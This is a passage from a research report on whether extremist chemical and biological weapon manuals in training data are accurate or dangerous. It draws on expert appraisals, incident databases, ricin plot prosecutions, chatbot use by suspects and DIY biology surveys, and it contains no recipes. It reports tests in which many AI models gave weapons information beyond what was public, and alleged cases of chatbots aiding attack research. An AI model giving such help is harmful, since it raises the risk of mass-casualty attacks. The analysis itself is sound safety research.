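FFI's public work covers related questions. Lia, Hegghammer and colleagues (2002), in *Atommateriale, gass og mikrober som terrorvåpen?*, reviewed 41 incidents in which non-state groups had used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or made serious attempts to get them, and described significant technical and political obstacles. Stenersen later turned from the quality of recipes to how people learn from them. *‘Bomb-making for Beginners’* examines online courses on making explosives that al-Qaeda sympathisers ran for one another. The courses attracted a lot of interest but few active participants. Evidence about learners matters for the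 third test because an expert reading a manual can only estimate what an untrained reader would manage to do with it.

### Islamic State, the far right and official reports

Later public assessments focus more on groups and threats than on the quality of particular texts. In *Jihadists' Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Dass compares the weapons programmes of al-Qaeda and Islamic State. He attributes both groups' failure to carry out large-scale attacks mainly to a lack of technical ability and difficulty getting materials. He expects future attacks to be small and local, carried out by individuals or independent cells using crude chemical or biological agents. This is consistent with Salama and Hansell's verdicts, but a group may fail for reasons unrelated to its manuals.

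Far-right material has received less technical attention. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 with a bomb and firearms, had circulated a long document that also discussed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Norway’s Anders Brevik* complains that nobody had seriously tried to examine that part. It largely agrees with an expert who had called Breivik's ideas on such weapons unrealistic, but it still calls for the assumption to be checked. This was reasonable, since people had dismissed the text partly because Breivik was in prison, even though others could still read it.

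Europol, the European Union's police agency, concentrates on finding and removing instructions, and whether they work makes little difference to that task. In 2023 it worked with special units from 17 countries to restrict access to online instructions for using high-risk chemicals in attacks (Harley, 2023, *Dozens of bomb manuals found in crackdown on terrorist groups*).

Europol's 2025 terrorism report mentions instruction manuals for explosives and 3D-printed firearms that extremists shared on social media. The *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) again connects online manuals with homemade explosives and does not appraise chemical or biological manuals. EU states reported 45 completed, failed or foiled attacks for 2025. Stabbing was the most common method, with 15 cases, followed by bombing with 11 and arson with 7. None of the listed methods was chemical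 or biological, although four attacks had no specified method. Jihadists continued to discuss complex attacks, but a lack of experience or suitable contacts held them back.

Defence24's *Europol and the new terrorism algorithm* criticises Europol for overlooking chemical and biological threats, and quotes the head of the vaccine company Moderna as saying in June 2026 that he was very afraid of bioterrorism. His remark is about what biology may soon make possible, and neither it nor Europol's omission shows whether the manuals already in circulation are any good.

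In 2025 Italy made it a crime to knowingly obtain or possess, for the purpose of terrorism, instructions on weapons, including dangerous chemical or bacteriological substances. The penalty is two to six years in prison. As Europol summarises it, the offence depends on the subject of the material and the person's intent, with no exception for instructions that would fail.

### Why pathogen instructions fail more of the four tests

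A chemical poison is a substance with fixed properties. A toxin is a poison produced by a living thing, but it is not itself alive and cannot multiply. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2026) places toxins in an "uncomfortable middle ground" between improvised chemicals and complex biological weapons, and notes that they remain technically hard to use effectively. A pathogen is alive, which makes written instructions less useful on every test.

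To use yeast again as a harmless comparison, advice that is true of one batch may be false of an older batch or another strain, which makes accurate instructions harder to write. Complete instructions would have to explain how to recognise a healthy culture, not just say that it "looks right". The reader also needs live yeast and some practice in handling it. A home brewer can buy yeast in a shop, but no text can supply a dangerous organism or the practical skill to work with it.

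Any accurate information about microbes in a manual is likely to be general microbiology, which fails the fourth test. Salama and Hansell found that the plague instructions drew mainly on a 1977 American textbook, which was available in libraries.

Al-Qaeda's own programmes followed a similar pattern, according to Dass. The leadership directly controlled the anthrax project and assigned it first to a Pakistani microbiologist and then to a Malaysian military medical officer with a degree in biochemistry. Neither had obtained a disease-causing strain by the time the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan ended the work. A separate programme on crude toxins and poisons had a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000, and small training camps chose their own projects. At least one camp reached the stage of testing on animals. The comparison is imperfect because the anthrax project ran for only about two years and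 might have got further with more time. Still, trained people with money and institutional contacts had more difficulty with a pathogen than the camps had with crude toxins, and an untrained reader with only a manual would start with far fewer advantages.

Manuals therefore seem weakest on pathogens, which could do the most harm because some spread from person to person. A toxin or chemical can injure only the people whom the available amount reaches. The evidence is thin, though, because Salama and Hansell's assessment of pathogen instructions covers only one bacterium.

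### Many copies of a few sources

Most extremist manuals are probably copied from other sources, so finding dozens of documents about the same substance doesn't mean that dozens of people worked out how to make it. Stenersen (2008), in *The Internet*, found that almost all the manuals on jihadist websites came from open sources. Many seemed to derive from English-language material such as US Army field manuals and "explosives cookbooks". Small American publishers had sold such books by mail order since the 1970s, and similar texts had circulated online for years before jihadists adopted them.

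Other manuals drew on the experience of fighters and trainers, or on notes from training camps. Some came from internet activists with little or no battle experience. The documents seldom included a date or origin, so readers could not easily tell whether a veteran or an enthusiast had written them.

Sympathisers repeatedly copied and republished the *Encyclopaedia of Jihad*. Its editors said that Arab veterans of the Afghan war against the Soviet Union wrote the original paper volumes. Scanned photocopies later went online, but repeated copying had made them hard to read. A group of supporters retyped the first volume, some 1,500 pages, and released it as a PDF in about 2002. They corrected some mistakes, added pictures and removed a dedication to the Pakistani government, whose support for the United States they resented. Another sympathiser added this version to a larger collection, which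 by late 2004 had about 300 Arabic documents totalling some 10,000 pages and about 50 English books and articles.

The same text had thus existed on paper, as a scan, as a retyped file and as part of a larger compilation. The retyping mattered most for training data, because text is much easier to extract from a typed PDF than from a scan. An auditor who only counts files would also count each new version as another document.

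Compilers of these collections do not necessarily select for quality. Stenersen describes them as sympathisers who gather everything on a subject into a convenient format. The larger collection later included a nuclear manual of nearly 800 pages, whose author said he had studied the subject on the internet for two years. This appears to be the manual in which Salama and Hansell found basic technical flaws. By April 2007 the collection's web page had recorded more than 390,000 visits, which indicates considerable interest but not whether the instructions worked.

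A manual copied from an easily found book fails the fourth test, except perhaps for readers who need it in translation. Filtering out the copy also changes little while its source remains in the training corpus. Deduplication would catch some close copies but would miss translations and heavily edited versions.

Copied manuals repeat the same errors, unlike the corrupted papers in Deep Ignorance, so a model could in principle learn those errors as if many sources agreed on them. No experiment has tested this with manuals, and the number of copies in any corpus may be too small for the repetition to matter.

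### Does inaccurate mean harmless?

If most manuals are poor, a developer might reasonably conclude that they can safely stay in the training data. A reader without laboratory experience often cannot tell that a step is wrong and has little idea what to do when it fails. Stenersen reports that even Abu Musab al-Suri, a jihadist strategist who wanted training to reach every Muslim home through the internet, advised against making explosives without an experienced chemist's supervision.

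Exaggerated claims can also waste a reader's effort. A document on the website of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch claimed that amateurs with $50,000 could make a biological weapon that would threaten a superpower. Salama and Hansell think al-Qaeda's leaders deliberately overstated their abilities to frighten enemies and impress supporters. Anyone who believes such claims may spend months on a hopeless project, buying materials and asking questions that could attract police attention. A bad procedure may also injure whoever tries it.

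That last point weakens the argument, because a procedure that is dangerous to the user is also dangerous to family members and neighbours. A manual judged poor overall can also contain a sound page. Salama and Hansell found the literature mostly amateurish, but judged one set of toxin instructions sufficient for a small amount of crude material. The Jamestown Foundation's *Emerging Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Threats from Europe’s Garage Extremists* argues that online information has made crude weapons easier to produce. It cites a German case in which the security services thought a man had probably followed instructions from the internet to make a toxin. Both sources concern crude toxins, so they don't contradict the poor verdict on pathogens.

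A manual with useless instructions can still do harm by motivating its readers. It might persuade someone that an attack is possible and justified, and that person might then look for better instructions or attack with a knife instead. Poor instructions also don't show that a group's intent is weak. US forces in Afghanistan found laboratories and writings on chemical and biological warfare, and Harmouch (2026), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, argues that these discoveries disproved the idea that al-Qaeda's interest was merely theoretical or exaggerated.

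Officials' warnings can encourage interest in biological weapons, just as extremists' boasts can. According to Dass, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote to a colleague that the group had become aware of these weapons' power after Americans repeatedly said how easy they were to make. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes some of the official American scenarios as ranging from "very highly exaggerated to hysterical". If exaggeration encourages attempts, a manual's overconfident claims may be among its more harmful features, and an appraisal of its recipes would not measure their effect.

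The newest objection is that a capable AI model could supply what a manual lacks, as human advisers already have. CTC Sentinel (2017), a journal on terrorism, describes an Islamic State adviser in Syria who allegedly coached plotters in Australia remotely. He arranged for a partly built bomb to reach them, gave them enough instruction to finish it, and passed on know-how for a device to spread poison gas. Until then, untrained extremists in the West had found high explosives difficult to make. A chatbot could not have provided the physical part of this help, but the adviser could also respond to the plotters' particular situation, which a manual cannot do.

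Direct evidence that chatbots fill the same role is limited. GNET cites analysts of chat transcripts who say chatbots can help users combine open information, check whether a plan is feasible and put its steps in order. The analysts are describing users who "already possess some relevant background", so this isn't evidence that a model can turn a bad manual into a good one for a beginner. Europol reports that extremists used AI applications for preliminary research on attacks, but it doesn't say how much this helped them.

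Other evidence is mixed. Language models substantially helped novices with the computer-based biology tasks set by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, but other models did not reliably find the errors in Poison Fountain's junk text. Neither experiment used a manual, and newer models are likely to be better at both tasks.

An inaccurate manual should not be assumed to stay harmless, because a model might be able to correct its errors. But such a model would need sound knowledge of the subject from elsewhere, most likely from papers and textbooks. Someone with access to the model would therefore gain little from the manual, and a developer who removed every manual from the training data would still leave that knowledge in place.

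## Plots and prosecutions involving such texts

An expert appraisal estimates what would happen if someone followed a manual, while criminal cases involve people who tried to, or who at least kept or shared such a text. Public databases cover hundreds of attempts to get or use these weapons, but they record much more about who made the attempts than about what those people had read.

### What the incident databases record

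*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes three databases on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the University of Maryland. One lists incidents with a known or suspected ideological motive, a newer one lists purely criminal incidents, and the third lists individuals from both categories.

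| START database | Records | Period | Share involving a biological agent | Toxins among the biological cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological incidents | 593 | 1990–2024 | 22.3% | 51% |
| Criminal incidents | 71 | Mostly 2014–2023 | 40.8% | 100% |
| Individuals | 541 | 1932–2024 | 45.3% | Slightly over half |

Only 284 of the 593 ideological incidents were attacks or attempted attacks. The rest were mostly plots that the police stopped or the plotters abandoned. Biological agents featured in about 132 incidents, but only 28 of these were attacks. That is roughly one in five, compared with about half of the chemical incidents. Part of this difference arises because many of the chemical attackers were insurgents in war zones, who had more resources and drew less police attention than a cell in a European city. Even so, people interested in biological agents seldom got as far as using one,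 and every biological attack or attempt since 2011 has involved a toxin.

START's researchers coded 106 variables for each incident and 50 for each person. Binder's overview mentions variables for motive, target, agent, education and previous experience, but none for where a person got instructions. Even education is unknown for 393 of the 541 people, because the databases rely entirely on public sources and newspapers often have little beyond what officials tell them. The databases therefore can't show how many plots began with a manual, a forum or a textbook.

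If lack of access to instructions were the main obstacle, attempts should have become more common as the web grew. Ideological incidents rose quickly in the early 1990s but have generally declined since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. This is weak evidence about the effect of texts, because policing, the fortunes of Islamic State and many other things also changed over those years. Still, the decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that putting instructions online produces a steady stream of attacks.

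People without an advanced education seem able to carry out deadly attacks. Binder counts 12 individuals acting alone who each killed at least five people, with 203 deaths in total. All had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. These figures cover every kind of agent, and chemicals dominate the databases, so they are weak evidence about whether an untrained person could produce a biological agent.

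### What predicts the pursuit of biological weapons

A study of the years 1990 to 2016 tested one group of predictors using binary logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome while holding the other factors constant. The study merged an earlier version of START's incident data with other terrorism databases to compare actors who pursued biological weapons with actors who did not. The outcome it measured was pursuit, which includes unsuccessful plots.

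The type of actor and its ideology were the most important predictors of pursuit. Pursuit was less likely in countries with greater ethnic fractionalisation, a measure of how likely two residents are to belong to different ethnic groups. Better governance also tended to go with less pursuit, although how strongly varied between measures.

Most of the individuals in the data were in the United States. As a result, acting alone, living in North America and living in a rich country were too closely correlated to all be included in the same model. The finding about actor type may therefore partly reflect how much easier it is to find lone actors in U.S. public records. The predictors covered characteristics of people, groups and countries, but not whether someone owned a manual, so the study cannot show whether having one makes an attempt more likely.

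### Five cases with a text in them

Individual cases are the only public evidence on that point. Of the five compared below, four involve ricin, a plant toxin, and the fifth involves a document about a pathogen.

| Case | How far it got | What stopped it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2003 | Notes and some supplies; laboratory tests found no ricin | Information from Algeria led police to a flat | One man convicted of conspiracy to cause a public nuisance; four others acquitted |
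| Syria, 2014 | Files on a laptop; no sign of an attempt | Rebels captured the laptop | No known prosecution |
| Cologne, 2018 | A small amount of ricin | Intelligence services noticed online purchases | Ten years in prison for the main defendant |
| Maniac Murder Cult, 2025 | Instructions sent, with no sign that anyone followed them | The recipient was an undercover officer | Guilty plea |
| Gujarat, 2025 | Work begun but not finished | A confidential tip-off | Charges filed in 2026 |

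The London case has the best-documented text. Kamel Bourgass, an Algerian, had written out poison recipes by hand in Arabic. Prosecutors looked for a link to al-Qaeda's training material from Afghanistan, but Duncan Campbell, a journalist who gave expert evidence for the defence, reported that lists in the notes were exact copies of pages on an American website. This is the only one of the five cases in which a text demonstrably came from the open web, where a crawler could also have found it.

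The Bourgass case also shows that early announcements can be wrong. Officials told the public in January 2003 that police had found traces of ricin. Government scientists soon established that there was none, but most people learned this only when the trial ended in 2005. Bourgass was nevertheless dangerous. He stabbed a police officer to death during his arrest and received a life sentence for the murder.

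The Syrian laptop belonged to a Tunisian who had studied chemistry and physics before joining Islamic State. The journalists Harald Doornbos and Jenan Moussa described its contents in *Foreign Policy* in 2014. Its more than 35,000 files included a short Arabic document on biological weapons that discussed plague, and a religious ruling that permitted weapons of mass destruction. The document is the only one of the five texts that dealt with a living pathogen. Nobody established who wrote it, how the laptop's owner got it, or whether he ever tried to use it. He had saved so many files that he may not have read this one or given it any special importance.

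In Cologne, a Tunisian supporter of Islamic State made some ricin in his flat. Investigators believed he had used instructions from the internet, and a court in Düsseldorf convicted him in 2020 of producing a biological weapon and preparing a serious act of violence. This is the clearest of the five cases in which written instructions seem to have led to a product. He never used the ricin, so the case doesn't show whether he could have harmed anyone.

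Michail Chkhikvishvili, the Georgian leader of the white supremacist group Maniac Murder Cult, distributed instructions for making bombs and ricin but made neither himself. He admitted sending them in a Brooklyn court after being extradited from Moldova, according to MCAC's *Leader of White Supremacist Group Pleads Guilty to Soliciting Hate Crimes* (2025). He had also planned and solicited a mass-casualty attack in New York City. His case shows how a manual moves between people through private messages, which no web crawl would capture.

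The text in the Gujarat case also seems to have been sent privately. The Federal's *Hyderabad doctor’s ricin terror plot* reports that a doctor from Hyderabad received encrypted instructions over Telegram from a Pakistan-based handler. According to Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat ATS foils Hyderabad doctor’s bio-terror plot disguised as business trip*, investigators found those instructions in chats and photographs on the suspects' phones. Nobody has said where the handler got them. He could have copied them from an old manual, in which case the doctor was unknowingly following a circulated text.

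ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* (2025) quotes an unnamed official as saying that the doctor had not completed the process and that forensic scientists still had to determine the product's purity. The official also said that "their process seemed to be perfect", but gave that opinion within days of the arrests, before the laboratory results. The London case is a good reason not to rely on it.

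The press accounts also conflict. Gujarat Samachar reports that all three suspects broke down and confessed when police asked what was in the car. ThePrint reports that police stopped the doctor alone, found the other two later through his phone, and believed these two did not know him. It also places the handler in Afghanistan. Indian courts do not normally accept confessions made to police, so the alleged confessions may count for little at trial.

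In May 2026 India's National Investigation Agency charged the three men before a special court in Ahmedabad. News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026) reports the agency's allegation that they worked under foreign handlers and planned mass poisoning in public places. Deccan Chronicle's *NIA Charges Three in ISIS Bioterror Plot* lists the charges, which are still unproven and include offences under anti-terrorism and firearms laws.

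### Toxins recur and pathogens hardly appear

Peter Bergen reaches a similar conclusion in his September 2026 review of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction for CTC Sentinel. He notes that none of the plotters in the London, Cologne and Gujarat cases deployed a ricin weapon, and calls such weapons in terrorists' hands "almost invariably duds". *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties. Ricin was the agent in 69 percent of the biological incidents in START's criminal database.

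These three sources agree partly because they draw on the same cases, so they don't independently confirm one another. Their conclusion is still fairly secure, because a successful mass poisoning would be hard to miss. The conclusion also fits experts' assessments of the manuals.

No one is publicly known to have produced a dangerous pathogen by following a circulated manual. The best-known pathogen attacks came from people with professional access. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher at a government laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. In 1984 a religious commune in Oregon, which had its own nurse and medical laboratory, made 751 people ill by contaminating restaurant food with salmonella. Binder likewise finds that sophisticated work with biological agents is extremely rare and limited to criminal cases involving insiders.

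Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is an exception to the rule about insiders, but it had far more resources than amateurs working from a manual. It had tens of thousands of followers, recruited scientists and received hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. It tried to spread pathogens and toxins in the early 1990s without causing any confirmed deaths. In 1995 it killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, a chemical weapon. Since a group with those advantages failed with biological weapons, a text alone is unlikely to be enough for a successful biological attack.

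Plotters who give up voluntarily may be more informative than those who are caught. Binder identifies 32 abandoned plots, 12 of which led to plots with conventional weapons. In 2016, a couple living in the UK planned a ricin attack before turning to a bomb. Binder suspects that more of the people who carried out successful conventional attacks may have considered chemical or biological weapons first. If investigators recorded what these people had read and where they got stuck, their cases would be a much better test of the instructions than arrests are. The databases lack this information, and the plotters may equally have given up because of cost, fear or a preference for bombs.

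### Suspects who used chatbots

A chatbot can serve some of the same purposes as a manual, and police have started to find chat histories on suspects' devices. In the clearest early case, a soldier blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. Police announced that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and released some of his questions. OpenAI replied that the model had given information already available on the internet and had also provided warnings. This establishes that he used the chatbot, but not whether it helped him more than a search engine would have.

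Interviews also provide good evidence that an organised group has used AI. CTC Sentinel describes research by Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University, who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram. They said they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and that Islamic State members had trained them in person. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction. Former members may exaggerate or misremember, but they had less reason than a defendant to hide what they did.

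The evidence for chatbot use in a toxin plot is much weaker. Alexe cites the Gujarat case as an early example, relying on Indago's *Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025). Indago sells software for writing intelligence reports, and that software drafted the assessment from 17 press articles. Staff changed only the formatting of the draft, according to a note at the end. According to the assessment, investigators found from the doctor's search history that he had used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and where to get them.

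The Federal's article, one of four that Indago cites for that claim, describes the handler's messages but doesn't mention a chatbot. The accounts by ThePrint and News On AIR don't mention one either. Another of Indago's sources may well have quoted an investigator saying so, so the claim could be true, but it remains an allegation that has passed through several sources. Even in Indago's account, the detailed instructions came from the handler, and the doctor used ChatGPT alongside them. He also had a medical degree, so even if the claim is true, the case would provide little evidence of what a chatbot can do for someone with no training.

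No court has yet ruled on the charges in a second Indian case either. Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) summarises a newspaper's account of a 7,500-page chargesheet over the car blast near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. The article misdates the blast to 2024. Investigators allege that one of the accused used ChatGPT to research an explosive device. They also describe him as the engineer of an al-Qaeda offshoot and his approach as "almost laboratory-grade", so he was probably not a beginner. The official cited by ThePrint had found no evidence connecting the blast with the ricin case, although the two happened within days of each other and some reports conflated them.

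Similar claims also arise in private disputes. KNST AM 790's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) reports a Charlotte man's lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT gave his estranged wife step-by-step details for poisoning him. The allegation led to a police investigation. The complaint contains only his account, and he has a financial reason to stress the chatbot's role. If the case reaches trial, the chat records could become public, and outside experts could check whether the answers were accurate and whether the same information was easy to find elsewhere.

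Some new prosecutions leave open whether the defendant used instructions. Phillips (2026), in *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*, reports that a federal grand jury indicted a 34-year-old man from East Cleveland for possessing ricin. The charges depend on what he allegedly had, so prosecutors do not need to prove how he learned to make it, or even that he made it.

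CTC Sentinel's review describes a history of failed plots but still expresses concern about the future. It cites tests by Tech Against Terrorism in which 15 of 27 AI models gave information on weapons of mass destruction beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave "real assistance" with making a weapon or planning an attack. Researchers asked the questions in those tests, so the results indicate what a suspect might get from a model now, while the prosecutions mostly reflect what people did with earlier models. Court cases usually lag the technology by a year or more, so the absence of a proven chatbot-assisted pathogen case is little reassurance.

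### Why the case record is a biased sample

Careless plotters, such as those who order supplies under their own names or talk to undercover officers, are more likely to be caught and appear in databases. They may also be worse at following instructions, so known cases could make the texts look less useful than they would be to a careful reader.

An early arrest also hides whether the instructions would have worked. Suppose 100 people follow a sound text, another 100 follow a useless one, and police stop 80 in each group before they finish. The public record would then contain 160 unfinished attempts, whose outcomes wouldn't show which text was sound. Only the remaining 40 people would test the instructions, and the 20 with the useless text might give up and never appear in any record. It would be a mistake to count the Gujarat case as a failure of the handler's instructions, because the police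 ended the attempt before anyone could judge the result.

The absence of attacks is better evidence than failed plots, but only for large attacks, because a toxin that kills one person may pass as natural illness. The criminal incidents in START's data account for at least 3,180 injuries and 64 deaths from all agents, mostly in cases that older databases excluded because the attackers had no ideology. A study limited to terrorism would miss the poisoners for whom a crude recipe might be good enough.

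Convictions for possessing or distributing manuals can also distort estimates of the threat. Under British law, for example, someone can be guilty of possessing a manual even if every recipe in it is wrong. In the Brooklyn case, Chkhikvishvili's offence was complete once he had sent the instructions with the legally required intent. Such convictions are good evidence that manuals circulate but not that they work, so counting them as foiled biological attacks would greatly overstate the threat.

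Many people must have read these texts without acting on them. One jihadist collection had recorded more than 390,000 visits by 2007, while START has identified 245 people worldwide who pursued biological agents over nine decades. The two figures measure different things, and one reader may account for hundreds of visits, but the gap suggests that very few readers ever act. A better study would compare the files on devices belonging to people arrested for biological plots with those of people arrested for conventional plots. If poison manuals were equally common in both groups, owning one would be a sign of general extremism but a poor predictor of a biological attempt.

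The best evidence for such a study is usually sealed. Courts have good reason to keep a working recipe out of the public file, and intelligence agencies protect their sources. START's researchers used no restricted government records and interviewed nobody involved in the investigations. Binder describes pre-sentence reports, which cover a defendant's background for the judge, as valuable but often unavailable because of privacy rules. Even less evidence becomes public after a guilty plea, because there is no trial at which experts argue over a text's origin. The London notes are unusually well understood because the defendants fought the charges and their expert traced the source.

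Openness varies by country too. The United States accounts for 62 percent of START's criminal incidents and 35 percent of the individuals. Binder thinks this is mainly because American courts publish more, and that many other countries may never identify the people involved. China reported 22 attacks by a single group in 1998 and only two other incidents from 1990 to 2024. A count based on public records therefore partly measures how much each government is willing to disclose.

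## Surveys of DIY biology communities and the text they produce

The public accounts of those five cases do not mention a community laboratory. DIY biologists are still relevant to training data because they write about practical biology on public web pages that crawlers can read. The reliability of that writing depends partly on who they are and what they do, and two surveys give some idea of both.

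### From a pub meeting to community laboratories

Writers began predicting amateur biotechnology around 2000, when scientists completed a working draft of the human genome. Some expected amateurs to explore DNA the way amateur astronomers explore the sky. In 2005 Rob Carlson described in *Wired* building a laboratory in his garage from equipment bought online. Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet (2013), in *Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology*, point out that Carlson was far from an amateur, since he had worked closely with the first synthetic biologists.

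The movement's best-known organisation, DIYbio.org, traces its origin to 24 May 2008, when about 25 people met in the back room of a pub in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to *About DIYbio.org*, they included a dozen graduate students, a few Harvard and MIT professors, and a teenager who had come with his father. Mac Cowell, who founded the organisation with Jason Bobe, asked whether it could become "the Homebrew Computer Club of biology", after the hobbyists' club that helped launch the personal computer. Early on, small groups met in bars to do simple experiments such as extracting DNA from strawberries.

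After the 2008 recession, shrinking biotechnology companies sold used equipment on eBay at prices hobbyists could afford, and groups began to pool their money and rent space. Genspace in Brooklyn was the first community laboratory to open in the United States, according to The Scientist, and BioCurious in Sunnyvale, California, followed. These laboratories rely on volunteers, paid classes and membership fees, which were around $85 to $100 a month in 2013.

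Estimates of the movement's size vary with who counts as a member. Grushkin and colleagues estimated 3,000 to 4,000 people in 2013, with at least 14 community laboratories in Europe and North America. Brookings counts more than 50 spaces and nearly 30,000 people in the United States alone, but its total includes "enthusiasts" and "followers" as well as people who do experiments. DIYbio.org's directory lists 64 community laboratories worldwide.

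DIYbio.org's mailing list had 1,514 registered members in November 2010, about 3,300 in 2013, and more than 5,100 by 2022, according to *Envisioning grassroots science* (Eireiner, 2025) for the last figure. Most members probably wrote little. In *Who makes up DIYbio and what are our goals?* (John, 2010), one member guessed that fewer than 50 of the 1,514 took an active part. If he was roughly right, the accuracy of the early archive depends on what a few dozen people knew.

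Recent growth has been uneven. British DIY biology peaked around 2016 and 2017 and has declined since. Eireiner (2025) reports in *Make your own laboratory* that Montreal's BricoBio closed its physical space in 2022 and that a Toronto group seems to have gone dormant. The mailing list has also slowed, so the largest public archive of hobbyist discussion is old. *DIYbio Global Mailing List* attributes the slowdown to people moving to social media and local groups.

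### The 2013 survey

Grushkin and colleagues conducted the first survey of the DIY biology movement for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. They ran the 26-question survey online from January to March 2013 and recruited people through the DIYbio.org message board, the forums of community laboratories and hackerspaces (shared workshops, mostly for electronics), and direct contact with community leaders. One randomly chosen respondent won a kit for building a DNA-copying machine. In total, 359 people replied, perhaps a tenth of the community.

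About 27 percent of respondents had a master's degree and 19 percent had a doctorate-level degree, a category that included medicine and law. Four in five lived in the United States. Of the 305 who said where they worked, 46 percent used a community laboratory, 35 percent a hackerspace, 28 percent an academic, corporate or government laboratory, and 26 percent their home. Many used more than one.

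Only 8 percent of respondents worked exclusively at home, and Grushkin and colleagues describe the other 92 percent as working in group spaces. Some of those spaces were professional laboratories. The published breakdown lists one person who worked only in an academic, corporate or government laboratory, but the totals add up only if that figure is 32, so about a tenth of respondents seem to have done all their "DIY" biology in such laboratories.

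Most respondents' skills were basic. In the previous two years, 45 percent had added a gene to bacteria and 13 percent had synthesised a gene. Grushkin and colleagues say the equivalent in computing would be like a community in which fewer than half the members had ever installed a program and few had written one.

The survey's most quoted finding is that 12 of the 210 people who answered this question (6 percent) had done work at biosafety level 2, which is for pathogens that pose a moderate risk. Level 1 is for organisms that do not cause disease, which people can handle on an open bench. Most of the level 2 work used human cell lines, which do not cause disease themselves but can carry infections. One respondent reported working with pit vipers and another on a system for detecting influenza. The survey could not establish what these two had done, or where.

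That result is reassuring about typical members but is much weaker evidence about unusual ones. People chose whether to take part, described their own work, and could skip questions, and 149 of the 359 evidently skipped the one on organisms. Anyone doing something alarming had no reason to mention it. Even if the 210 who answered had been a random sample, and none of them had handled anything above level 2, the result would still have been consistent with about 1.4 percent of the community, or some 50 of 3,500 people, having done so.

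Recruiting through forums and leaders also favours people who belong to groups, so the 8 percent figure for solitary home workers is probably too low. The survey's designers had a stake in the results. Grushkin co-founded Genspace, and Bobe of DIYbio.org helped with the questions. These ties are a reason to want a second survey by someone else, though they don't make the numbers wrong.

### What later surveys add

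Anna Verena Eireiner, a sociologist at the University of Cambridge, surveyed DIY biology communities from March to November 2021. She recruited through Twitter, Facebook, Slack, email lists and meet-up groups, and got 152 usable replies. She reports the survey in *Extra-institutional science* (Eireiner, 2025). Her two other 2025 articles rely on interviews she held between 2020 and 2022, and one of them also uses the survey, so the evidence is older than the publication dates suggest.

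| | 2013 survey | 2021 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 359 | 152 |
| Work in a community laboratory | 46% | 53% |
| Work in their own home | 26% | 50% |
| Work in an academic laboratory | 28%, including corporate and government | 20% |
| Work in a company laboratory | Included above | 13% |
| Education | 46% had a master's or doctorate-level degree | 76% had or were studying for a natural science degree |

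The share of respondents with a home laboratory nearly doubled between the two surveys. Some of the increase may be real, but the pandemic made shared spaces hard to use in 2021, and the surveys offered different answer options. Only 107 people answered the 2021 question. Eireiner also warns that her recruitment probably favoured well-connected people over those who work alone.

Fifty-seven percent of her respondents worked or had worked in academia. She argues that "DIY" refers more to making do with few resources than to amateurism, and she describes the movement as professional science done outside institutions.

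In 2013 Grushkin and colleagues reassured policymakers partly by saying that most members were still learning the basics. Eireiner's respondents were largely trained scientists, which changes this argument for regarding the community as safe. Trained scientists should write more accurate posts, but they can also do more in a laboratory. Her article is mainly about careers and workplaces and has little to compare with the 2013 figures on organisms.

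### What DIY biologists write online

DIY biologists tend to publish what they do. In the 2013 survey, 73 percent of respondents placed themselves at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of openness about their work, while 6 percent preferred privacy. Grushkin and colleagues expected many of them to post results on blogs and websites rather than submit them to journals.

Much of this writing is about equipment, and roughly 40 percent of the 2013 respondents had built some of their own. The designers of OpenPCR, a DNA-copying machine that cost $600 as a kit when commercial ones cost more than $2,000, put the plans online for anyone to use. Hobbyists also write about sourcing, because many suppliers deliver only to institutions and they have to rely on second-hand marketplaces and friends with university jobs. They also post beginners' protocols, requests for help when an experiment fails, and a great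 many messages about meetings.

Self-experimentation is rarer but attracts more attention. In 2020 a group called RaDVaC published instructions on its website for making and taking a home-made COVID-19 vaccine. Some people use the word "biohacker" in a different sense, to mean someone who tries to improve their own body. On Reddit and Discord, they exchange advice on injecting unapproved peptides. Bad advice mainly endangers the person who follows it.

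Groups' own websites are a more formal source. *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio* examined the mission, ethics, safety and security statements on such sites in late 2019, and cautions that organisers often write these statements and may not speak for the members. These pages are easy to crawl, but they contain more statements of principle than laboratory advice.

The main study of ordinary discussion is Meyer and Vergnaud's *The rise of biohacking* (2020), which combined text-analysis software with a closer reading of messages on the DIYbio mailing list. It divides the list's history into a first phase, when people exchanged knowledge and methods and organised locally, and a second, when they paid more attention to the community's survival and independence. In June 2021 Meyer posted to the list the abstract of an article analysing the DIYbio Google Group (Meyer 2021). The abstract describes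 the group as a forum that people used to discuss science, arrange meetings, form groups and make announcements.

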